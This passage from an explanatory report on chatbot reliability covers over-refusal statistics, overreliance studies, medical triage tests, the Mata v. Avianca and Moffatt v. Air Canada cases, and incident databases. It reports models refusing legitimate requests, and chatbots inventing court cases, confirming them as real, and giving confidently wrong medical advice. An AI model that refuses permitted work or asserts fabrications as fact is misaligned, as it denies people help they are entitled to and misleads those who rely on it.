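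Anthropic reports a similar pair of measures. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, responded harmlessly to 99.78 per cent of harmful requests and refused 0.23 per cent of harmless requests on sensitive topics, compared with 0.05 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card, Alignment and Safety*, a review of the card, argues that the first measure has so little room to improve that the second is now the real test. But the first measure can also fall, as it did for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model that scored 97.84 per cent, 1.4 points below Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Section 8*, a summary of part of its system card.

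Anthropic reports that the more recent Claude Opus 5 has high rates of harmless responses and one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious computer security requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but it also refused more legitimate ones. These figures can't be used to rank Claude against GPT-6, because each company writes its own test requests and grades the responses by its own policies.

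Developers can reduce the trade-off in two ways. With "safe completions", which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5, the model can give a partial or general answer instead of either helping fully or refusing. Developers can also use information from outside the conversation. OpenAI lets vetted biology organisations get answers that it withholds from the public, and it applies stricter limits to accounts that its systems flag as risky. OpenAI concedes that account-level enforcement is "a coarse tool", and its systems may flag some valuable defensive work.

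### One user in a million

OpenAI says that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week. If a safeguard fails just one user in a million each week, the number of people it fails is

1,200,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1,200

every week, or about 62,000 failures a year. The rate is hypothetical, and many such failures would do no harm. But a safeguard that works for 99.9999 per cent of users in a week would count as excellent in most tests, and at this scale it would still supply a steady stream of lawsuits and news stories.

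Nobody can tell from the published scores whether guardrails fail more or less often in ordinary use than in tests. OpenAI builds its main safety tests from cases that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. In the GPT-5 test, 9 per cent of suicide-related replies fell short, but multiplying that rate by the number of users would give a meaningless figure.

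Testing on ordinary conversations has the opposite problem, because rare failures hardly ever turn up. If the failure rate is p, the chance that n independent conversations contain no failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A developer would need roughly three million conversations without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below one in a million per conversation. After 3,000 conversations without a failure, the rate could still be one in a thousand. If a service had 1.2 billion weekly users and one in a thousand of them met such a failure each week, 1.2 million people would be affected.

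A company can find very rare failures only by monitoring its product after release, and only if its detectors recognise them. Closer monitoring also means that software, and sometimes employees, will examine more private conversations. Over-refusal also affects many people even when it is rare. In a product with 1.2 billion weekly users, a filter that wrongly blocks one user in a thousand each week turns away 1.2 million people, some of whom may have been asking for help.

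## What happens when people rely on wrong answers

A chatbot's wrong answer does most of its harm when someone acts on it, as when a patient stays home because of it or a lawyer repeats it in a brief. Experiments on how readers respond to such answers often include a comparison group, but the participants usually face no real consequences. Court records and news reports describe real consequences but rarely show what would have happened without the chatbot.

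### Doubting, checking and acting

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on people who use AI to get something done. It distinguishes reliance (acting on an answer) from scepticism (recognising that an answer may be wrong or need checking) and verification (checking it against another source). Studies often conflate the last two with reliance, but any of the three can happen without the others. A customer may doubt a chatbot's account of an airline's refund rule but book anyway because the terms are long. Another may read the terms, misunderstand them and miss the error.

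All 18 studies in the review's table measure reliance, but only six examine verification and only two examine scepticism. So when a warning fails to change people's decisions, researchers often can't tell whether users never doubted the answer, doubted it but didn't check, or checked and found nothing wrong.

*Behavioral indicators of overreliance* (2026) recorded what 77 people did on screen as they solved quizzes, summarised articles and planned trips using a model whose answers contained planted false information. The users who relied on the model most copied whole paragraphs and didn't try to understand the task first. They also accepted false information after hesitating over it, so a warning that only made them hesitate more might not have helped.

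### Long answers, explanations and citations

In experiments that Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues published in 2025, people overestimated the accuracy of a model's answers when they read its usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

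Asking a chatbot how sure it is may not produce the same benefit. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) had chatbots judge how urgently people in mental health crises needed care and rate their own confidence. The chatbots rated their confidence as high in 95.6 per cent of 1,665 cases, including all 23 in which they underestimated an emergency.

In a 2025 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, explanations increased people's reliance on both right and wrong answers, while source citations reduced their reliance on wrong ones. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that a citation makes an answer easier to check, whereas an explanation may only make it feel complete.

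Citations can also mislead people who do check them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 dermatology physicians with CORA, an assistant that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. Each physician first answered 16 questions alone. They then saw CORA's answers and sources, judged whether the sources supported each answer, and could change their own.

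The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They changed 110 of 736 decisions from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. The table covers the cases in which only the physician or only CORA was right at first.

| Physician's view of the citations | Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to CORA's answer | Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
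| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. The number of cases is small, and the researchers did not assign the level of support at random. A physician who already found CORA's answer convincing may have been more likely to think its sources supported it.

Telling physicians to trust such citations less would not necessarily help. In the 144 disagreements with an apparently supportive citation, CORA was right 121 times, and the physicians' final answers were right 101 times. The physicians would therefore have been right more often if they had always followed CORA. But they would also have given up all 23 of their own correct answers, which might be unacceptable if CORA's errors in those cases were dangerous.

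In three other randomised trials, doctors working with AI did not clearly do better than the AI alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises these trials, which compared doctors using AI with doctors using conventional resources. In the first, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In the second, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher on decisions about patient care but took longer. In the third, from 2026, AI improved diagnosis whether doctors consulted it before or after forming their own opinion.

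People who use AI in place of a search engine may not notice that their decisions have got worse. In one experiment described in Blanchard and colleagues' review, people chose cars using either a traditional search engine or a search tool built on a language model. The language model tool sometimes gave incorrect product details, but people found it more satisfying to use even when their decisions were less accurate. A company that judges its chatbot by customer satisfaction could miss this problem.

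### Whether warnings help

A simple safeguard is a line near the chat box warning that the chatbot can make mistakes. In a randomised trial published in 2026, Kıyak and colleagues showed this warning to medical students who were using ChatGPT to work out diagnoses, but it did not change how far the students followed ChatGPT's advice. In a 2025 experiment by Spearing and colleagues, a message discrediting AI as a source lowered people's general trust in AI but did not significantly reduce the influence of specific false statements it had generated.

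A general warning applies equally to every answer, so it does not help readers decide which ones to check. It can lead them to trust all answers a little less, including the correct ones. Bo and colleagues (2025) compared three methods in a trial with 400 people: a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that left users to work out the final answer themselves. Each method reduced excessive reliance in at least some conditions. But people generally did not get better at telling good advice from bad, and some grew more confident after relying on the wrong answer.

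More specific warnings look promising. Cabrera and colleagues (2023) gave people descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail, which helped them catch its errors in three kinds of task. An airline that knows its chatbot confuses refund deadlines could put a warning beside answers about refunds, though fixing the fault would be better. The evidence is still limited. No study in the review varied the subject of the answers, so nobody knows whether users check medical or legal claims more carefully than others.

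Advertising can also undo the effect of a warning. Blanchard and colleagues point out that the organisation posting the disclaimer also markets the chatbot, and telling users it is reliable encourages them to treat its answers as already checked.

### The Oxford study of medical advice

More than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT for health and wellness advice, according to an OpenAI figure quoted in *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026). In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about their symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten everyday scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

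The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, and most used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The table shows the percentage of cases in which at least one relevant condition came up.

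| Stage | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.7 | 99.2 | 90.8 |
| Mentioned during a conversation with a participant | 65.7 | 67.0 | 73.2 |
| Named in the participant's final answer | Under 34.5 | Under 34.5 | Under 34.5 |

The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with people using models. If a third of the people using models named one, about 47 per cent of the control group did. Each of the four groups chose the right level of care in only about 43 per cent of cases and tended to underestimate how serious the problem was. Command R+ could search the web, but its users did no better.

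Much of the loss did not involve a false statement by the model. The researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16 the participant's first message left out important information. The participant supplied more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models also suggested too many conditions, an average of 2.21 per conversation, of which 34 per cent were correct. Participants then listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7 per cent were correct, so they were barely better than chance at picking the right suggestions.

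Some answers were dangerous. Two participants described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a type of bleeding around the brain, in very similar words. The model's advice was to seek emergency care in one case and to lie down in a dark room in the other. One participant explained a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

The experiment ran from August to October 2024, and developers have since replaced these models with stronger ones. A newer model might ask better questions, which would address much of the problem, but exam results and tests with simulated patients would not prove that it had. All three models usually reached the pass mark on medical exam questions about the same conditions. When the researchers replaced the participants with a language model playing a patient, relevant conditions appeared in 60.7 per cent of final answers, but the simulated patients and real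 people did well in different scenarios. The real participants were only imagining their symptoms, and someone in pain might describe them more fully or might be too frightened to do so.

### Fifty questions for five chatbots

In a 2026 study in *BMJ Open*, about half of chatbots' answers to medical questions were "problematic", meaning they could plausibly lead a lay person to ineffective treatment or to harm if followed without professional guidance. In February 2025, the researchers put 50 questions to each of five chatbots, ten each on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts in each field rated 30 per cent of the answers somewhat problematic and 19.6 per cent highly problematic, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*.

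The researchers chose subjects in which misinformation is common and wrote questions to push the chatbots towards bad advice. One was "Which alternative therapies are better than chemotherapy to treat cancer?", which assumes that some are. Others were more neutral, such as whether the carnivore diet is healthy. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions "somewhat" or "highly" problematic* quotes the researchers' caution that this approach may have overstated how common problematic answers are. The 50 per cent figure therefore applies to difficult questions, not to health questions in general.

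Open-ended questions, which usually asked for a list, produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers, and the other nine came from closed questions, which often had a single correct answer. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on nutrition. They declined to answer only twice in 250 attempts and rarely added caveats.

The chatbot versions tested were already old when the results appeared. Hedrih (2026), in *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice*, lists them as Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3, ChatGPT 3.5 and Grok 2. Reports disagree about Grok. BMJ Group says 58 per cent of its answers were highly problematic, while LBC's *AI chatbots often ‘hallucinate’ and give inaccurate medical information, study says* gives 58 per cent as the share that were problematic to any degree. LBC's reading is more likely, because BMJ Group's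 would give Grok 29 of the 49 highly problematic answers, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that the chatbots did not differ significantly overall.

The published accounts give no scores for doctors or search engines on the same questions, so the audit can't show whether the chatbots left people worse informed than they would otherwise have been. Someone who searches the web for alternatives to chemotherapy will also find bad advice.

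### Missed emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports a test that began two days later. The researchers wrote 60 case descriptions and varied each in 16 ways, for example by changing the patient's race or adding a friend's reassurance. The chatbot, running on a small "thinking" version of GPT-5, had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to an emergency department.

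The chatbot chose a less urgent option for 33 of 64 emergency prompts (52 per cent). All 64 came from two medical situations, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In one asthma case, the chatbot noted an early sign that the patient was not breathing well enough, then reasoned that the patient could still speak in full sentences.

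The researchers also tested four textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis, and the chatbot judged all 128 prompts about them correctly. Adding those prompts to the total would reduce the share of missed emergencies from 52 to 17 per cent. Neither figure is an estimate of the share of real emergencies ChatGPT Health misses, because the real share depends on which emergencies people bring to it. The tests suggest that it recognises dramatic emergencies better than ones that become dangerous gradually.

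*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) objects to the format of the test. The instructions required a single-letter answer and barred the chatbot from asking questions, unlike in ordinary use. The researchers gave the basic version of each case to six newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. On the same four emergency cases, the models underestimated the urgency in 17 per cent of responses with the original instructions. When the researchers rewrote the cases as a patient might describe them and let the models answer freely, the share rose to 50 per cent. It was 21 per cent when the models had to answer the rewritten cases with a single letter.

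Free answers were not necessarily more dangerous. Every free answer counted as an error recommended same-day care, which the graders placed in the 24-to-48-hour category. Many also told the patient to go to an emergency department if certain signs appeared. Such advice may be reasonable if the patient can judge those signs, but the Oxford study gives reason to doubt that many could.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not have access to ChatGPT Health, so they could not show that the original results for it were wrong. All the errors their models made under the original instructions came from one asthma case, which supports the finding that this condition is difficult. Their results give good reason to reject 52 per cent as a general rate, but not to dismiss the danger.

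ChatGPT Health also has a guardrail, a banner with a suicide helpline, but it appeared unpredictably in the original study. In one case, a 27-year-old man said he had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 versions without test results but in none of the 16 that added normal blood tests, even though normal results do not make suicidal thoughts less dangerous.

Later models still miss urgent cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three chatbots on breathing problems, including 50 responses from each to high-risk cases. ChatGPT-5.5 underestimated the urgency in 8 per cent of these responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16 per cent and Grok 4.1 in 22 per cent.

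People make triage errors too. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* compared triage by nurses and two chatbots with physicians' assessments of about 1,500 children. Nurses agreed with the physicians in 53.1 per cent of cases, ChatGPT 4o in 76.1 per cent and Grok 3 in 47.0 per cent. In *Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy of Ada Health and WebMD*, a 2023 study of 37 emergency patients, the older symptom checkers from Ada and WebMD gave unsafe advice in 14 and 19 per cent of cases, against 22 per cent for ChatGPT 4.0 and 41 per cent for ChatGPT 3.5. Whether a chatbot makes triage safer therefore depends on the model and on what the patient would have used instead.

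### From a chatbot to a court sanction

The best-known invented citations come from *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case in which a passenger sued an airline over an injury from a serving cart. His lawyer used ChatGPT to look for precedents, and it produced several nonexistent court decisions. The lawyer asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, and the reply was yes. His firm then cited the decisions in a filing.

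The airline's lawyers could not find the cases, and the judge ordered the firm that had cited them to supply copies. It submitted texts that ChatGPT had also generated. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers involved and their firm 5,000 dollars. He objected to their failure to check the citations and their insistence on them after others had raised doubts, but not to the use of AI itself.

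The lawyer had at least some doubt, since he asked whether a case was real. His check failed because he asked the system that had produced the error. A search of an ordinary legal database would have exposed the problem in minutes, as it did for the other side.

Later courts have also treated such errors as the lawyer's failure rather than an excusable fault in a tool. Blanchard and colleagues cite a Canadian custody dispute from 2024, *Zhang v. Chen*, in which a lawyer had to pay costs and audit all her files after submitting invented cases. In 2025, an Ontario judge ordered a lawyer in *Ko v. Li* to explain why she should not be held in contempt. In December 2025, a federal court in Oregon treated false legal authorities in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* as a failure of professional checking.

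Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with material hallucinated by AI. It listed 1,434 cases worldwide on 14 May 2026. Most involve invented citations, but some involve false quotations or other arguments. The people responsible include professionals and litigants without a lawyer.

The count shows that three years of publicity, fines and warnings had not stopped people from filing invented cases, but it does not measure how often chatbots mislead lawyers. It leaves out false citations that nobody noticed and those that a lawyer withdrew before the judge had to rule. It also grows when judges and opponents check more carefully, even if lawyers' behaviour stays the same. It can't give an error rate without the total number of filings prepared with AI.

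Errors are still relatively easy to catch in court, because an opponent has a strong reason to check every citation and a judge can demand the source. If someone gives up a valid claim in a tenancy dispute after a chatbot gives them a wrong answer, no opponent has a reason to correct the mistake, and no database will record it.

### News in 14 languages

In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC published a study of how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answer questions about the news. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked questions in 14 languages and assessed more than 3,000 answers. They found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers.

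The assessors checked whether each answer was accurate, was supported by its sources, separated fact from opinion, and gave enough context. Sourcing was the most common weakness, with serious problems in 31 per cent of answers, such as missing or misleading attributions. Twenty per cent had major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information. An answer could have both faults, so these shares may overlap. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76 per cent of its answers, mainly because of poor sourcing.

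The headline figure of 45 per cent could include answers with correct facts but a badly chosen source, so it is not a hallucination rate. Misattribution can still do harm, because readers may blame a broadcaster for a claim it never made.

The broadcasters have an interest in the result, since AI assistants use their journalism and compete for their audience. They also did not grade human-written news summaries by the same criteria. That baseline matters because Maynez and colleagues, using a strict test in 2020, found unsupported material in most of the opening sentences written by BBC journalists. The broadcasters' study measured only the quality of the answers, not how many readers believed them or opened a source to check.

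### Consultants and researchers

In the cases above, the user could in principle have checked the answer before acting. Someone who reads a consultant's report or a published paper expects its authors to have checked its contents already.

In 2025 the Australian government published a review of the computer system behind its welfare penalties. The consulting firm Deloitte had written the review for about 440,000 Australian dollars. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that did not exist. The review also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee and issued a corrected version, in which it disclosed that it had used an OpenAI model.

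The department said that the review's substance and recommendations had not changed. That may be true if the conclusions rested on evidence other than the false references, but a reader can't easily tell whether they did. The government had paid for a review it could rely on, and an outsider found the faults only after publication.

Peer review has also let invented references through. In January 2026 GPTZero, a company that sells tools for detecting AI text, reported at least 100 invented references in papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. It found them in just over 50 of the 4,841 papers it scanned, or about 1 per cent. Several expert reviewers had approved each paper. GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding such errors, but anyone can check whether a cited paper exists. The conference replied that a false reference does not necessarily invalidate a paper's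 results.

Researchers made mistakes in references long before chatbots. *High Rates of Fabricated and Inaccurate References in ChatGPT-Generated Medical Content* (Bhattacharyya, Miller and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier estimates that between 4 and 48 per cent of citations in published papers are inaccurate. It also reports that 47 per cent of the 115 references ChatGPT-3.5 produced were fabricated. These are different faults, because a reader can still find the real paper when a citation has a wrong page number or misreports a finding, but an invented reference has no paper to find. An invented reference can also spread if another author copies it without looking it up.

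The Deloitte and NeurIPS cases suggest that readers and reviewers often treat a reference list as a sign of care without opening the references. Chatbots make that habit riskier because they let writers produce plausible references with almost no effort.

### The hikers on Mount Shasta

Three hikers used Gemini to plan a climb of Mount Shasta in northern California in 2026, and rescuers had to bring them down. The county sheriff said Gemini had advised them to take far less food and water than they needed, according to a Financial Express article based on a *Chicago Tribune* report. They had planned an eight-hour ascent but did not reach the summit until 7 pm. They then tried to descend in the dark and spent the night in a canyon.

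The advice caused the emergency only if Gemini gave it, the hikers followed it, and better advice would have led to a different outcome. The sheriff's statement supports the first point, though the published account includes no transcript. The hikers' questions also matter, because advice that is adequate for a fast eight-hour climb may be dangerous for a slower group. A chatbot can't adjust its advice for the hikers' experience or pace unless they provide those details or it requests them.

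Even if Gemini's advice was as bad as the sheriff says, it explains only part of what happened. Having too little food and water would make a night on the mountain more dangerous and might have slowed the climb, but it does not by itself explain why the hikers kept climbing to the summit so late in the day. With more water, they could still have been descending in the dark. Financial Express says it is unclear how much of the incident was due to the hikers and how much to their exchange with Gemini. On this evidence, the chatbot probably made a bad situation worse, but nobody can show that it caused the emergency.

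A baseline would help here as well. Suppose that a share r₁ of hikers who plan with a chatbot need rescuing, and a share r₀ of otherwise similar hikers who plan with a guidebook or website. Then the share of rescues among chatbot users that would not have happened without the chatbot is at least

(r₁ − r₀) / r₁

If 3 in 1,000 hikers who used a chatbot needed rescue, compared with 2 in 1,000 otherwise similar hikers who did not, the chatbot would have caused at least a third of the rescues among its users. These rates are made up. No one has published real ones for Mount Shasta, and hikers who choose a chatbot may differ from the rest in experience. Even a reliable figure would not identify which rescues the chatbot caused.

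The formula gives only a minimum because a chatbot can harm some people while helping others. In the Oxford study, people with a chatbot chose the right level of care about as often as the control group, so the minimum is close to zero. The same result would occur if the chatbot changed nobody's decision or if it misled some people and corrected as many others. Chanda and colleagues could distinguish these cases because they recorded each physician's answer before and after the advice.

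Such before-and-after records rarely exist outside experiments. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the invented cases could be traced to ChatGPT, and the lawyers' decision to file them was on record. In the Raine case, the conversations survive but the parties dispute their effect. For the hikers, the most useful evidence would be the full conversation with Gemini and an account of what they had planned to carry before they asked.

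## How errors are reported and who answers for them

Most wrong answers stay in private chats that only the user and the company can see. The rest come out because somebody had a reason to publish them. The public knows about Gemini's packing advice to three hikers on Mount Shasta because rescuers had to fetch them and a sheriff talked about it. If the hikers had come down tired and thirsty but safe, the advice would have stayed private. Anyone who wants compensation must also show that the law makes a company answerable for text no employee wrote.

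### Who decides what becomes public

| Channel | Who decides what appears | What it counts | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| System cards | The developer | Scores on tests the developer chose | Tests the developer left out, and failures after release |
| Independent tests | Researchers and testing companies | Wrong answers to a fixed set of questions | Private conversations and many companies' own chatbots |
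| Journalists' tests | Reporters and editors | Bad answers on matters of public interest | Routine questions, and often any comparison with people |
| Court records | People who sue, and judges | Disputes that reach a court | Harm that nobody discovers, and private settlements |
| AI Incident Database | People who submit reports, and the editors who accept them | Events in which someone alleges harm or near harm | Most of what the press ignores |
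| OECD monitor | Software that scans the news | News events that a model classes as incidents or hazards | Most of what the press ignores |

A developer can drop a test from its next system card without explaining why, and it decides which doubts about a model to publish. Some of OpenAI's testers had doubts about the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, but the public heard of them only after the release had gone wrong. Independent testers have less reason to present a model favourably, but they can't control how others interpret their figures. For example, GPT-5.5's 86 per cent can be mistaken for the share of all its answers that were false.

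Court records contain the best evidence on single cases, because each side can challenge the other's account, but they are very selective. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* describes one American suit over a chatbot's false statements that went to arbitration, where the outcome may never become public, and another that the parties settled after four months. In June 2026 the law professor Eugene Volokh counted only nine such suits in US courts, in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits*. Damien Charlotin's worldwide database of decisions on hallucinated material in court filings had passed 1,400 entries by May 2026. Much of this gap is probably because errors in court filings are easier to discover, whereas someone whom a chatbot falsely calls a criminal in a stranger's chat may never find out.

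Incident databases try to bring scattered cases together. The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, accepts reports from anyone. Its editors decide whether a report describes an AI incident and whether it belongs with one already on file. Most of the reports are news articles, so an event that no journalist covered is unlikely to be included. The database records allegations, so an entry does not prove that the harm occurred or what caused it.

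The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, relies more on automation. Its monitor collects news stories and uses a model to sort them into incidents, in which harm has occurred, and hazards, in which it could occur. One entry, *Google Faces Defamation Lawsuit Over AI-Generated Falsehoods* (2026), is about the American activist Robby Starbuck. The OECD labels the entry's summary as AI-generated and warns readers not to treat the monitor's contents as its official view.

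The warning is justified here because the summary apparently mixes up two episodes, the kind of error the monitor is meant to record. According to the summary, Google's chatbot Bard accused Starbuck of sexual assault. But the court's opinion dates the assault accusations at issue to August 2025 and later, more than a year after Google merged Bard into Gemini. Bard's 2023 statements concerned a white supremacist and Starbuck's execution.

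### How the count can rise while the rate falls

The number of incidents in a database depends on three quantities, and only one of them describes the technology's reliability:

reported incidents = N × r × q

Here N is the number of times people use AI systems, r is the share of uses that cause harm, and q is the share of harmful events that somebody reports and an editor accepts. Suppose people ask chatbots 100 million questions in one year, one answer in a million does harm, and a tenth of the harmful answers reach the database. The database will list 10 incidents. The next year people ask 400 million questions, the harm rate halves, and journalists take more interest, so a fifth of the harmful answers reach the database. It will now list 40 incidents, four times as many, although each answer is half as likely to do harm.

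Real counts have the same problem. Stanford University's AI Index reported 233 incidents from the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56 per cent more than for 2023. By OpenAI's figures, ChatGPT's weekly users roughly tripled between November 2023 and December 2024, from 100 million to 300 million. If incidents had kept pace with users, they would have tripled too. The slower growth in incidents does not prove that chatbots became safer, because the database also covers self-driving cars, faked videos and much else, and nobody knows how q changed.

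Incident entries are also hard to compare because of how they are dated and counted. The OECD filed its Starbuck entry under July 2026, when a judge ruled, although the chatbots had produced the statements between 2023 and 2025. A chart of such entries over time therefore partly reflects how quickly courts rule. A database may also use one entry for a single bad answer and one entry for all of Grok's sexualised images.

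Estimating a failure rate requires knowing how often people use a system and detecting failures in the same way every year. Developers know how often people use their systems but rarely publish those figures by type of use. Until they do, incident databases are more useful for finding kinds of failure that no benchmark covers than for estimating rates. For example, an evaluator who reads fifty entries about false criminal records could write a test for that failure.

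### Tests for newsrooms

Journalists also criticize the scores that companies publish for their AI tools. In Columbia Journalism Review's *Journalists Need Their Own Benchmark Tests for AI Tools* (2025), Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar argue that the industry's tests rarely measure what matters in a newsroom, such as whether a tool represents an article accurately and credits the right source. They quote the AI researcher Nick McGreivy, who compares letting developers judge their own tools to letting drug companies decide which drugs go on sale.

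They also cite a study of Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking, which found that large companies had privately tested many versions of their models and released only the best scores. This inflates a ranking even if nobody cheats on the questions. If a company tests ten equally good versions, and the random error in each score has a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will on average be about 15 points too high.

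If a newsroom relies on a model's high score for a broad skill, it can also misjudge how well the model does a narrower task. OpenAI promoted GPT-5's visual reasoning, and in the journalists' own tests the model was slightly better than before at working out when and where a photograph was taken and who took it. But the investigative group Bellingcat found it significantly worse than an older OpenAI model at working out a location from a picture.

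In the summer of 2025, researchers at Northwestern University invited 23 journalists to design a benchmark for news. The group settled on six uses: extracting information, searching by meaning, summarising, converting content from one form to another, background research and fact-checking. It also ran into obstacles, because newsrooms have different editorial standards, realistic test material may be confidential, and the work needs funding.

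Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar therefore also recommend that each newsroom write "fail tests" for the errors that would harm it most. A court reporter might check whether a tool ever reports an accusation as a conviction. Such a test is relevant and takes little work, but a small one can make an editor too confident. After 20 questions without a failure, an editor can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate on similar questions is below about 14 per cent. That is a good reason for newsrooms to pool their questions, as the workshop's organisers want, while keeping enough of them private that developers can't train on them.

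### Air Canada and the bereavement fare

The simplest claim against a company comes from a customer who followed its chatbot's advice and lost money. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two flights and applied in time, but Air Canada refused the refund because its policy excluded requests made after the trip.

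The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which handles small claims, treated a chatbot's error as *negligent misrepresentation*. A claimant has to prove that the company owed them a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading and was made negligently, and that they reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Rivers (2024) found that the airline owed its customer this duty and had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate.

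Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He treated the chatbot as part of the website. The airline also pointed out that the chatbot had linked to another page with the correct rule. Rivers replied that customers had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another, or to check one against the other.

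Moffatt had paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars. The reduced fare would have been 979.48, including taxes and charges, so the damages were 650.88. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to 812.02.

Lawyers often cite the case, but it settles less than that suggests. Business Law Today notes that it is not a court decision, and the private-law scholar Steve Hedley, in his 2024 piece *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. Moffatt used it nearly three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it may not have been a language model. Rivers's reasoning applies either way, because he considered only whose website the chatbot was on.

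The main open question is whether a company can protect itself by contract. Air Canada relied on its terms but never produced them, so Rivers rejected the defence for lack of proof. *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (Daly, 2024) continued an exchange among scholars in which one participant asked whether such terms would hold up against a consumer in Canada. A court could have to decide that if an airline produced its terms.

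### Walters and the reader who did not believe it

In defamation, the person harmed is usually someone other than the chatbot's user. Mark Walters, an American radio host and gun-rights advocate, sued OpenAI in 2023 after a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a real legal complaint. The summary included a false claim that the complaint accused Walters of fraud and embezzlement.

In May 2025, Georgia judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial in a radio host's defamation suit over an answer ChatGPT had given a journalist. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) explains that she based her decision on OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT could be inaccurate and on the journalist's admission that he had not believed the answer. Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025) reports her holding that a reasonable reader in his position could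 not have taken it as fact. MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025) quotes her finding that ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" the journalist.

Walters also had to show that OpenAI was at fault. American public figures must prove *actual malice*, meaning the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Walters argued that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing it could hallucinate. Cason did not accept that this general knowledge was enough, and Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known this particular answer would probably be false.

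In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, Goldman considers the suit bogus but dislikes the court's opinion. He reads it as implying that a developer that takes steps against hallucination can never have acted with actual malice. He also worries that the court's reliance on industry standards will lead to expensive disputes in later cases over what those standards are. The ruling does not settle cases in which a reader believes the falsehood or the company has already heard about it, and most of the later suits allege one or both.

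### Suits by people who complained first

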